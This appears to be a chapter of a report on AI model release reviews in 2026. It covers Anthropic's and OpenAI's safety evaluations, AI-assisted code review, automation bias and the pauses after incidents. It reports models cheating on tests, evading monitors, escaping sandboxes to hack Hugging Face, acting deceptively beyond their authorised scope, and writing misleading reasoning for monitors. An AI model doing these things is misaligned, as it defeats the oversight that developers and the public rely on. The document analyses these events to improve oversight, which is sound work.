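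The researchers had no comparable figure for the patients whom quicker approvals helped, so they could not say whether the rush did more harm than good. If regulators are usually too cautious, a less demanding review might be an improvement, but that would be a reason to relax the standard for every drug, not only for those that happen to be decided before a holiday.

Some of the patients' groups that had campaigned for faster reviews later had doubts. Carpenter and colleagues quote an AIDS campaigner who regretted that the push for speed had led to the release of drugs with known toxic effects before anyone had rigorous evidence that they worked. Patients got drugs earlier, but without some of the information they needed to use them well.

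Briefly delaying selected approvals would do much less harm than returning to the review times of 1991. Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators could limit each month's approvals to twice the monthly average of the previous 11 months, or review again in January any drugs approved just before the year-end. Even a two-week wait for a drug that prevents 1,000 deaths a year would lead to about 38 more deaths. Regulators can estimate that harm from clinical trials, but an AI developer considering a two-week hold has no equivalent measure of the good its model would do.

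## AI help with review: Anthropic's assessments, code and mammograms

A developer can give part of a review to AI instead of delaying a release or hiring more reviewers. A model can read thousands of transcripts overnight without tiring. But if it misses a fault, the people who rely on it may not look for that fault themselves. Anthropic's 2026 system cards describe both the help and the risk, and studies of programmers and radiologists have measured how sharing the work with a machine affects people's own checking.

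### The evidence behind Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Three of its teams tested the model for dangerous abilities and summarised their findings in a report, which a separate Alignment Stress Testing team criticised. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive made the final decision. The table, based on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, separates the automated evidence from the evidence that depended on human judgement.

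| Question | Automated tests | People's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Could it replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher? | The model passed most of them, so they could no longer rule this out | Survey of 16 staff, and impressions of its work on long tasks |
| Had it crossed the next threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons? | The model exceeded several warning levels | Trials with PhD-level biologists, and red-teaming by more than a dozen experts |
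| How dangerous were its hacking skills? (no formal threshold) | The model had outgrown the existing tests | Hands-on testing by staff |
| Did it misbehave more than Opus 4.5? | Audits of thousands of transcripts | Reports from staff who tried the model, and outside testers |

Anthropic answered no to the first two questions, but said it was less certain of both answers than before. In one biology trial, experts using Opus 4.6 wrote a procedure for reconstructing a virus and made an average of 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18. An average below 1.8 would have concerned Anthropic. It had lowered this threshold from 4.5, which made it harder to trigger, but 6.6 is well above both figures. Experts using the previous model averaged 5.6 errors but had four days instead of three, so it is unclear whether the new model was less helpful.

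### A survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic surveyed 16 members of its technical staff to replace tests that had become too easy for Opus 4.6. The survey asked whether better tools and supporting software could make the model a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Staff were to answer yes if they thought the probability was over 50%.

Eleven thought this was unlikely, three thought it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had said yes. Each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic therefore reported that none of the 16 believed the model could reach the threshold.

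The follow-up may have corrected real misunderstandings. Some of the five had also said that the model probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help, which is hard to reconcile with it replacing a researcher. But Anthropic describes no follow-up with the other eleven, some of whom may also have misread the question, and rechecking just the yes answers can only reduce the number of yeses. The five may also have felt some pressure when their employer asked them to explain an answer that could complicate a release.

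Anthropic had not decided in advance how many yes answers would count as crossing the threshold. Its earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of its models, but this one deliberately included other staff. Anthropic gave reasonable arguments for and against this change. Heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, but people who rarely use a model know less about what it can do.

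The company's conclusion rested primarily on this survey, according to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do unaided. Surveying more people would have made the result depend less on who took part, but it would not have corrected an error they all shared, such as underestimating what better tools could add.

Anthropic did reduce the harm a wrong answer could cause. Opus 4.6 already had the level of security required at the next threshold. The other requirement is a written case that the company has dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals, and Anthropic published a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk a few days after the launch.

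### Using Claude to repair Claude's tests

Anthropic disclosed that its staff used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that ran the model's own evaluations, to analyse the results and to fix problems "under time pressure". The company recognised that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, could tamper with the tests designed to expose it.

Anthropic considered this risk small for Opus 4.6. It thought models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. The second reason is partly circular, because some of the tests for such goals may have run on software the model had helped repair. In its account of the repairs, Anthropic mentions no independent check of them. The Alignment Stress Testing team reviewed the report on the model's capabilities, and outside organisations ran tests,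 but neither amounts to inspecting the repaired code.

Even a model with no intent to sabotage could fix a test so that it runs smoothly but measures something slightly different, and a hurried engineer could approve the change. Anthropic warned that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand" as models improve and schedules stay short. thezvi's post *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who objected to the repairs and to how much of the evaluation Claude models had done. thezvi thought he would probably have been comfortable with the release if there had been time to test the model properly.

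AI help also found real faults. When Anthropic tried using Claude to compare results across its autonomy tests, the analysis exposed grading errors and other problems with the test software. The analysis also found that Opus 4.6 had used forbidden solutions in two parts of a programming test, the same behaviour that staff had discovered in Opus 4.5 by reading transcripts themselves.

After the release, an improved cheating detector flagged cases that Anthropic's automated checks had missed, three in one capability test and 14 in another. The corrections changed no score by more than a quarter of a percentage point. Missing a few cases has little effect on an average score, but even one missed case could be important in a safety test.

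### Later Claude models

Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, review a nearly finished draft of its alignment assessment for Opus 4.7. According to the technology site All Things How, Mythos wrote that the assessment was put together under time pressure and had less evidence from internal use than some earlier ones. Anthropic broadly agreed. An AI reviewer can evidently recognise signs of a rushed review, but this does not supply the missing evidence.

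By September 2026, Anthropic was relying on a different mix of evidence to assess AI research ability. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 concluded that the model was far from able to replace the company's researchers. It cited internal measures, which did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and external tests, whose findings were consistent. For biological weapons, Anthropic relied partly on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, an earlier model whose weaknesses had kept it below the higher threshold. Opus 5.5 still had several of those weaknesses.

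Anthropic's most comprehensive test for misaligned behaviour was an automated audit covering thousands of simulated scenarios. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported that the model had achieved its best result so far on this audit. Such tests often use one AI model to play the user and another to judge the answers. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* summarised Anthropic's own warnings that AI judges can overlook harmful information, prefer longer answers and favour models from the same company. A judge may also rate an answer as safe because it contains a warning, even if harmful instructions follow.

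Anthropic has also tested whether a model can judge the quality of proposals for safety research. The model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the researchers agreed with one another.

Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, led to a sharper dispute. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi wrote that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes" whether the model has crossed a threshold. He thought this usually produced good decisions and agreed that the model had not reached the higher biological threshold, but he rejected Anthropic's conclusion about how much it accelerated AI research. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up this work at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, though the estimate concerned a different internal model of similar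 ability. If the threshold is a doubling, an estimate this uncertain can't establish whether Anthropic has crossed it, so someone has to make a judgement.

### Code review after a rise in output

Software companies also have to decide how much checking to leave to AI, and they keep detailed records of who reviewed what. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the main version.

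The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then it was labelling about 90% of pull requests as written by AI, and the total number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times the level of early 2025. The number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

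| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

A rough calculation from these figures suggests that each reviewer did about as much detailed review as before. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were later 310. The number that received written comments from a reviewer rose from 39 to about 65, but there were also 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each commented on only about a tenth more. He and colleagues likewise found that the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. On the same scale of 100 initial pull requests, the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

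An approval without comment may still follow a careful reading. Reviewers also did not approve AI-written code more readily than other code. After the researchers accounted for the author, the month and the size of the change, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments after the mandate and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. The decline in human review affected the company's code as a whole.

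Developers merged about the same share of pull requests as before. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. He et al. concluded that there had been no sudden drop in quality. A manager who looked only at these two figures might go further and conclude that review was as good as ever.

A steady merge rate is weak evidence of steady quality if reviewers have become more lenient. Reverts are better evidence because they happen after a fault has got through review, but somebody has to notice the fault first. Suppose 4% of changes contain a serious fault, and developers notice and revert half of those changes, so the revert rate is 2%. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 8%, but developers know the code less well and notice only a quarter of the faults, the revert rate is still 2%. The share of changes with an undetected fault has tripled,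 from 2% to 6%.

Developers can also correct a fault with a new change instead of a revert. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests of all kinds. The researchers had no records of the faults, so they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. They found that in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, a developer was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. But this check would miss faults that a colleague fixed or that surfaced months later.

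This evidence comes from a single company that is unusually keen on AI. Studies of public code are more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covered code from 224 organisations working on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written changes was typically eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most changes made by people working with AI closed without any explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the code got such changes approved faster than core developers did.

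AI can help reviewers as well as authors. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Most of them also checked whether AI-written comments were valid, which takes time. The results did not support the idea that AI review eliminates review overload.

### Automation bias

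Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine without checking it enough. People either overlook a problem because the machine has not reported it, or follow a wrong suggestion even though other information contradicts it. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that both experts and beginners make these errors, as do both teams and individuals. Training and instructions do not reliably prevent them.

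People are more likely to leave a machine unchecked when they are busy. In a 1993 experiment, volunteers steered a simulated aircraft, managed its fuel and supervised an automatic system that monitored the engines. They often missed the system's failures, particularly when its reliability had been constant. When supervising the system was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures. A safety team that turns to AI because it has too much to read is therefore likely to check the AI's work poorly.

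*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) measured how strongly wrong suggestions affect radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

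| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists did better than the others but still gave the correct rating less than half the time. The study compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it does not show how well the radiologists would have done without any. It was also a test with no patients at risk, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep using a system that is wrong in 30% of cases.

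These results matter because a second reviewer is most useful when their errors are independent of the first reviewer's. Suppose an AI model checks 100 dangerous transcripts and misses 20. A person who also reads all 100, and misses one in five whether or not the model flagged them, will catch 16 of those 20 and let four through. But if the person misses 80% of those 20 because the model didn't flag them, 16 get through, only four fewer than the person would have missed working alone.

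### The Swedish mammography trial

AI help can work despite automation bias. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden with more than 105,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

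| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with nearly the same rate of false alarms. Some tumours would never have caused harm, so finding more is not necessarily an improvement. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result but before the next scheduled screening. These include cancers that the radiologists missed.

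The interval-cancer results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. It showed that the reduced workload did not lead to many more missed cancers, but not that AI reduced their number.

The radiologists in the trial were probably subject to automation bias too, and may have looked less carefully at images the software had rated as low-risk. But the trial measured the combined performance of people and software, so its results include any such effect. It used one screening programme, one type of software and fairly experienced radiologists, so another hospital might not get the same results.

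### Which of these conditions a model release meets

MASAI's researchers could find out who had cancer, because a biopsy settled most suspicious cases and women whose cancer the readers had missed eventually developed symptoms. AI developers have no comparable test for whether a model has hidden goals, but they can create known answers for some other parts of their review. OpenAI, for example, has tested its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents, as Kumari reported. Even Anthropic's staff survey included a forecast that the company could check three months later by trying to build the replacement researcher.

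Follow-up is also harder for AI releases than for mammograms. The Swedish researchers tracked each woman for two years, whereas Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced those models only seven weeks after Opus 5.5. Users report faults after a release, but a developer may never learn that someone used its model to plan an attack. There are also too few release decisions for a trial like MASAI, but there are enough transcripts. A developer could randomly assign some transcripts to two human readers and others to one reader with AI help, after planting known faults in both groups.

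The mammography software had no incentive to call an image normal, although the company selling it had a commercial interest in the trial. Unlike a tumour, an AI model may also be able to learn what the software checking it tends to overlook. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without triggering automated monitors. If people read only the transcripts that such monitors flagged, they could miss the most worrying ones.

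In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every image, however low its score, which limited the damage from this kind of error. For an evaluation as large as OpenAI's simulation of Astra, reading every task even once would take thousands of hours.

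## Releases and training runs held back in 2026

A developer can hold a model back when reviewers find a serious fault or run out of time to rule one out. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in the summer and autumn of 2026, stopping training runs, restricting work inside the company and, in one case, abandoning a release. These decisions are the best public evidence that a developer can withhold a model despite commercial pressure. But several of them came only after a model had already got around the limits set on it, so they are weaker evidence about the review process.

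### The August and September pauses

In July, OpenAI agents being tested escaped from an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its 18 August post, OpenAI cited both this breach and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity as signs that more capable models carry growing risks.

By then OpenAI had already restricted work on Astra. On 7 August, when it disclosed that it could not rule out the Critical threshold, it paused internal Astra work that did not meet its strengthened controls, Reuters reported. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning on models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks by trial and error and earns rewards for success, which can also teach it to cheat. OpenAI used the pause to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring, according to PYMNTS's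 *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

OpenAI held back its largest planned run of this kind for longer. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was strengthening safeguards in the meantime. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September. Without knowing the original launch date, outsiders can't tell how much the August measures delayed the release, if at all.

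In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing. It halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A spokesperson told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that Anthropic had also delayed a recent model's pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from a huge body of data, to allow more security work.

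OpenAI's next pause began after a model in training got past the company's network restrictions and reached the internet on 20 September. The pause covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. It lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's later account.

| When | What the company held back | What prompted it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
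| From 7 August | OpenAI: work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls | Evaluations could not rule out a Critical rating | Unclear |
| August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The Hugging Face breach and the evidence about Astra | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same two developments | Until 28 August |
| Summer | Anthropic: external cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training environments | Probably Claude's unauthorised access during tests | Several weeks for the training environments |
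| September | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model's access to the internet | 11 days |
| 28 September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Cancelled |

A pause adds review capacity only if reviewers can spend it reviewing. For the invented team of six, with 180 usable hours a week, an 11-day pause provides about 280 hours, or just under a third of one full review. If the same people must investigate the incident that caused the pause, they may be further behind when it ends than when it began.

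### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, but on 28 September Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, announced that the company would not release the model. The Wall Street Journal first reported the story, and *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes the Journal's account of the test results at length.

The model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, meaning that it did not always tell users honestly which actions it had taken. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls scope authorization, as it continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

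Jain told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain also described a trade-off, since a model that stops at every obstacle stays within its permissions but gets little done, which OpenAI calls laziness. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, so holding it back meant giving up a real improvement, and the decision was harder than the list of failures suggests.

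OpenAI treated the cancellation as separate from the September pause because GPT-6.1 Astra was not among the models whose training it had stopped. Sam Altman told CNBC that the decision was part of the normal course of business. The company hoped to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning and build later GPT-6 models from it.

The cancellation is the clearest public case of OpenAI keeping the promise it made after the April 2025 GPT-4o update to block launches over behavioural faults. This time it had more than testers' impressions to go on, because the new model scored worse than the model it was meant to replace on tests for deception and for staying within scope. The cancellation shows that measured results can stop a release, but not whether testers' unease would be enough without them.

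OpenAI gave up some competitive ground by holding back the release, though much less than if it had withheld a whole generation. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so customers still had a recent model, and thezvi thought the release cycle had become so fast that OpenAI could skip one release without serious harm. But he also thought the decision left Anthropic in a strong position, because Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 5.5.

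Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, warned in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may leave the underlying problem in place. Reviewers would need evidence that the improvement holds outside those tests, and gathering it takes longer than rerunning the same evaluations.

GPT-6.2 Astra, released seven weeks after the cancellation, drew complaints that it abandoned tasks. Such complaints would be expected if OpenAI had overcorrected towards caution, but nobody has shown that this was the cause.

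### Safety cases and stage reviews

OpenAI's earlier rules dealt mostly with finished models. The agents that hacked Hugging Face were still being tested inside the company, so a check just before release would have come too late. Altman made a similar argument on 14 September, according to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*. He said OpenAI now prepared safety cases before "certain" reinforcement learning runs that it expected to make a model much more capable. He added that such measures were expensive but worth it, and that pacing development did not mean stopping it.

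Two weeks later, on 28 September, OpenAI published its first guidelines for these safety cases. It wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called a full safety case an "aspirational north star", because models at each new level of ability behave less predictably than an aircraft or a nuclear reactor.

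The technical guidelines cover alignment (whether a model does what people intend), containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several of the measures:

- People and AI agents check the training data for tasks that reward cheating.
- Staff track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels that block further progress.
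- The developer stores records of what its agents did in a form that nobody can alter later.
- A live monitor alerts a person on call and automatically pauses a run before it leads to harm.

Software does some of this work, but people must still read data by hand, answer alerts and decide whether the documentation is convincing. The guidelines therefore increase the need for qualified reviewers earlier in development. But those reviewers may find a fault months before launch, when plans are easier to change.

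The guidelines also call for dissents in the form of pre-mortems, in which staff imagine that a run has gone badly wrong and work out why. According to thezvi's summary, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would have to approve a run. Specifying who must approve a run is a step towards the recorded sign-off that was missing from OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update. thezvi wanted the board and members of the technical staff to have a veto too, so that approval would not rest with one level of management alone. He also wanted OpenAI to count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up.

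On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a wider system with three stages. During research, OpenAI trains and tests a model in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) without live internet access. In internal deployment, employees use the model for their own work. In external deployment, customers get access. OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage and requires a safety review before the model can advance.

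While a model is still in research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring, because it can't yet be sure how the model will behave. Once employees start using the model, it may have access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its code, so OpenAI depends more on the model's own alignment and on limits built into the surrounding system. A reviewer who approves the move from research to internal use must therefore judge whether the later protections can take over from the earlier ones, and tests inside a sandbox give only indirect evidence of that.

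OpenAI has also built a control system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to IT之家. This shortens the time between the decision and the halt, but a monitor or a person still has to notice the problem first.

OpenAI says the new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". The release dates don't show a slowdown, since new versions came faster that autumn than in the year before, but the company might have released even more without the reviews. To measure any delay, outsiders would need the dates OpenAI originally planned for each release.

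### What OpenAI can still decide for itself

In its November post, OpenAI wrote that its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. Under that wording, a model could advance without the group's involvement. This may be sensible, since a senior panel that examined every small internal model would have less time for the dangerous ones. But it also lets those responsible for a schedule influence which decisions get extra scrutiny.

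Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, leadership can also reject the group's advice. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, and OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn them into fixed practice. Altman had spoken of safety cases before certain runs, while the guidelines recommended documentation for any frontier run. A company can follow a recommendation less closely when it is short of time.

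OpenAI also set the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed. Barez noted that the company had not publicly defined what staying within scope and authorisation means. He welcomed the cancellation but argued that such decisions should not depend on a voluntary process alone.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, acknowledged in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, particularly during development. However, it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers. OpenAI has since agreed to admit assessors from four outside organisations, ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

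### What employees said about the pace

In July, before most of these holds, Johannes Heidecke left as OpenAI's head of safety systems, and research chief Mark Chen sent staff a memo that Wired reported. In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and that "release cycles have come down greatly in turn". He said this had made safety work harder to coordinate.

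His remedy was to have the safety teams report to Mia Glaese, whose new job covered both research and safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. This was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had merged safety into research. Chen's reason was that safety staff should take part earlier and more directly in decisions about models, products and releases, according to 苗 (2026) in *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？*, a Chinese article on turnover in safety teams. Earlier involvement could help them find faults while there is still time to fix them, but their manager is now also responsible for the research that their objections would delay.

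OpenAI then broke up the Preparedness team, which tested whether its models could help with biological or cyber attacks, and moved the work to other groups. The source is a blog post, *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team* (Goryachev, 2026), which relays a Financial Times report of 17 August. If the staff kept doing the same work in their new teams, review capacity may not have changed. Knowing how many people were involved would settle the question, but the post does not give enough detail to work that out.

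*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) provides more direct evidence that a release date affected a safety decision. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees emailed top executives that they were concerned OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could ship on time. According to the employees, who remained anonymous, OpenAI added no security measures. The New York Times viewed the messages, so this account rests on more than the employees' memories.

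Those employees had already spotted the danger, but managers decided that the schedule mattered more. More hours for reviewers would not have helped, just as more testing time might not have changed the decision on o1 in 2024. The employees would have needed the authority to stop the tests, or a rule that required someone else to stop them.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and published an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. The Indian Express reported that in three and a half years at the company he had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. He wrote that OpenAI was failing to take the care he thought necessary as it "sprints from one launch to the next".

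Robinson objected most to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems emerge. He wanted redundancy like that in nuclear power and aviation, where no single human error or machine failure should cause a disaster. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he felt he should have stayed to fight for change, but found this nearly impossible because events moved so fast.

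OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage and secure, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It could point to two examples from the previous fortnight. Robinson's opinion deserves weight because he saw more of the release process than almost any other public critic, but it is a judgement of the general level of care and can't be converted into an error rate.

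A dispute over OpenAI's firing of the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni raised doubts about whether staff would feel free to object. The company fired them shortly before or after Robinson's essay appeared. Its research leaders wrote that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

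The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and he believed he lost his job because of it (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal article, reports that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. The fired researchers said they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

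Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but a colleague who believes the researchers' version may want stronger evidence before reporting a fault. That would weaken the pre-mortems that OpenAI's guidelines call for, since these depend on people saying openly what could go wrong.

On 24 November, Mills reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Mills had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some employees wanted to keep such models inside the company, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

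Researchers told her that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the monitors. If so, reviewers with plenty of time could still reach the wrong conclusion, because the record they read would be false.

OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. The Hugging Face breach, which unreleased models carried out, supports the point about internal models. Withholding a model protects customers, but outsiders can still be harmed by what it does during tests or internal work.

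### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. He alleged that the company had knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and had misled the public about its precautions. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports his claim that the Hugging Face breach was the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid model development ahead of safety. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

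Bonta called the breach one of 80 known incidents. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, his office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. No court has yet tested the allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for identifying misaligned behaviour.

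Bonta claims that OpenAI's leaders chose speed, and his suit does not depend on whether reviewers were tired or short of time. His claim is closer to what the two employees described to Frenkel and colleagues than to an account of reviewer fatigue. If he is right, hiring more reviewers would not fully fix the problem.

### Holds, escapes and missed faults

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence among these decisions that review works. Tests found the faults before release, and OpenAI acted on them despite a planned launch. The restrictions on Astra in early August also began with evaluations. In September, by contrast, OpenAI paused training only after a model had reached the internet.

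During the previous pause, OpenAI spent part of August securing its research environments, and it restarted its largest run on August 28. Just over three weeks later, a model found a gap in the network restrictions. Unless the gap opened in the meantime, the August checks missed it.

The holds do not show what share of faulty models passed safety sign-off. OpenAI made eight main releases between August 2025 and November 2026 and is known to have cancelled one model in that time. Sign-off caught every faulty model if the cancelled one was the only one with a serious fault, but it missed three out of four if three of the released models also had serious faults. The public record would look the same in both cases until those faults came to light.

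It is also uncertain whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have done harm. Andrea Baronchelli, a complex systems researcher at City St George's in London, agreed with OpenAI's decision but pointed out that the published information does not show how likely the model was to cause damage. OpenAI may have correctly caught a fault, or it may have responded to a false alarm that was worth accepting.

The 80 incidents involved agents that escaped control during testing, not faults in models that reviewers had approved for the public, so they don't fill the gap. But they suggest AI developers are sometimes slow to learn of their own failures or to disclose them. Companies have often reported such incidents weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

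Better evidence would come from OpenAI's internal records of what reviewers knew at each gate, what they recommended and what leaders decided. Bonta says in his complaint that OpenAI has answered his subpoenas mostly with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. If the case goes ahead, a court could order the company to hand over more, including the emails in which executives told staff that the tests could not wait.

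## Outside reviewers and the time they are given

External assessors are people or organisations outside a developer that test its models or check its safety work. They range from government institutes to small non-profits, and they already see some of the internal records that a court might order OpenAI to hand over. They can relieve a developer's overloaded reviewers if they add review time of their own, but they are as rushed as the developer's own staff if they get a model shortly before launch and must finish by the same date.

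### Access before a launch

Outside testing before release goes back several years. OpenAI has given independent assessors early checkpoints since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Britain's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared the results with its US counterpart, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*.

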